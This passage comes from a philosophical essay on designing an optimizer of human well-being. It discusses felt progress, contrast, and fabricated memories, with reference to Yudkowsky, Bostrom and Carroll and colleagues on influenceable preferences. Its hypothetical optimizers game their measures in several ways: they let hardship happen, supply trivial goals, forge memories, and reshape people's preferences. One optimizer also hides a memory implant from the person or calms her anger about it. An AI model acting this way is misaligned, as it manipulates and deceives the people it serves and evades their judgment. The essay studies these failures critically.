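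The stroke patient and Anna differ in who caused the loss. A better rule would give the optimizer no credit for repairing damage it did itself. This rule also covers parents who move to Underwhelming Town. But it doesn't cover hardship that an optimizer merely fails to prevent, and a powerful enough optimizer could get most of the hardship it needed by letting it happen.

The optimizer doesn't have to damage anything if it can supply easy goals. It could give Anna a thousand small tasks a day, such as matching coloured tiles, and she would really complete them all. If each completed goal counts equally, an afternoon of matching tiles scores higher than learning the Bach. Weighting goals by size stops the optimizer from splitting one goal into a thousand, but size can't mean difficulty alone, because counting all the tiles in a large city is very difficult but has little value.

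Kauppinen's formula deals with this by including how valuable a goal is apart from the story. Feldman similarly proposes adjusting pleasures for how much their objects deserve to please anyone. Bradley remarks that it is hard to say what makes something worthy of pleasure. This is harder for an optimizer than checking whether Anna practised, because the practice-room log records how long she played but not whether it was worth doing.

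### Whether invented hardship is kinder

The truth condition can lead to a worse childhood. When the woman at 90 remembers her childhood all her life, the optimizer scores 530 by making those twenty years actually miserable. Without the condition, it could score 610 by giving her twenty good years and a false memory of misery. If these were the only two options, forging the memory would be kinder.

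The optimizer could also give her a happy childhood and let her remember it. That scores only 450, because the measure counts her relief again and again but doesn't count the fond memories she would have instead. Most people would choose that childhood for their own child without hesitation. So the fault is that the measure gives too much weight to contrast. The truth condition makes that fault more dangerous because it rules out fabricated memories, the easy way to produce the contrast.

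Fabricated memories of hardship also cause harm. A woman who falsely remembers a deprived childhood has false beliefs about the people who raised her. She may stop visiting parents who were always kind to her, and they won't know why.

People can often learn the useful lessons of hardship without suffering or being deceived. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, knowing that nobody is about to die. They learn to stay calm, and their pride in this is justified. To give people the benefits of hardship, an optimizer would usually do better to train them this way than to fabricate their memories.

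### What designers of good futures propose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, explicitly rejects fabricated achievement because he values discovery itself as well as the joy of it. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls meeting the futurist Gregory Stock, who had predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be much more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was a reason to make sure he never started taking them.

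*Value is Fragile* (2009) places this in a larger argument about powerful minds that have almost all human values but lack one. Without the human dislike of boredom, such a mind might replay a single excellent experience forever. Without the idea that feelings should be about something real, it might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. The second example closely resembles an optimizer of felt progress. The first suggests that adding only a truth condition is not enough, because a mind could also replay the same real success forever.

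*Continuous Improvement*, another essay from 2009, considers how life might keep getting better over a very long time, given that people get used to what they have and evolution did little to make them stay content. *Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises*, from the same year, begins with a computer game that listed at the start all the abilities a player could gain later. Yudkowsky thinks this was a mistake. He wants people to have good reason to look forward to good things without knowing exactly what they will be.

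That last condition roughly requires hopes to be true, which rules out the false hopes in the five-stage example. But forged memories can make a false hope reasonable, so what justifies the hope must also be true.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world in which technology has solved all practical problems. Nobody needs to work, and many other activities lose their usual point. People don't need to exercise if a drug keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge in their brains. One of Bostrom's answers is that people can have artificial purposes, as they do in games. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but aims to get it there with a club.

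If Anna's aim is to learn the violin by practising, installing the skill in her doesn't achieve it. Such an aim rules out shortcuts and requires real effort. But an optimizer could still forge her memory of having made the effort, so an artificial purpose needs the truth condition as much as any other. Requiring effort also doesn't make a purpose worth having. An optimizer that can influence people's aims could make everyone love matching tiles and then satisfy that love with real progress.

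### Which Anna should judge

The system can change whether Anna thinks tiles are worth her time, and whether she would rather have a real past at the bank or a false one with a violin. Her own judgment therefore may not settle the question.

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most methods for getting AI systems to do what people want treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead model preferences as changing over time, sometimes because of the system's own actions. They show that a method designed for fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

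Suppose that on the evening before the machine implants the violin memories, Anna the banker rates keeping her own past at 60 and having those memories at 20. The next morning, with the memories in place, she rates them at 90 and would hate to lose them. Her past at the bank now seems to her like a dull life that happened to someone else, and she rates it at 30.

The machine should leave Anna alone if her earlier self is the judge. But if each moment is scored by how Anna sees things at that moment, the machine should go ahead, because breakfast with the violin memories scores 90 and breakfast with the bank memories would have scored 60.

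Anna's answer will depend on what the system did even if she is asked ten years later, which sounds fairer because she has had time to reflect. She will be glad that nobody touched her past if she kept it, and glad to have the violin if she got the implant. A system that aims at the highest later rating gives her the implant. Her rating may collapse if she finds out in the meantime and is furious, so the system has a reason to keep her from finding out or to calm her down.

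The earlier Anna's one advantage over the others is that the machine hasn't changed her yet, but that doesn't make her judgment wiser. If the earlier self always decided, nobody could turn a bored child into a musician, because the child would have chosen to watch television. A system that could influence Anna's preferences for a year before asking her could also easily get around the rule.

A stricter rule would let the system act only if every version of her would prefer its action to being left alone. This rule blocks the implant, because the banker objects, but it also blocks the music lessons. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of judging such a system, including versions of all the rules above, and find that each either risks influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

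None of these rules depends on how the system brought about the change, yet that seems to be the main difference between the implant and the lessons. A teacher also changes what a pupil enjoys, and a good one may change it completely. But the pupil can complain about the scales, skip a week, or quit in the second year, and if she stays she can still remember that she used to prefer television. The Anna with the implant has no such memory of the banker to compare herself with, and would have to ask the machine what she used to want.
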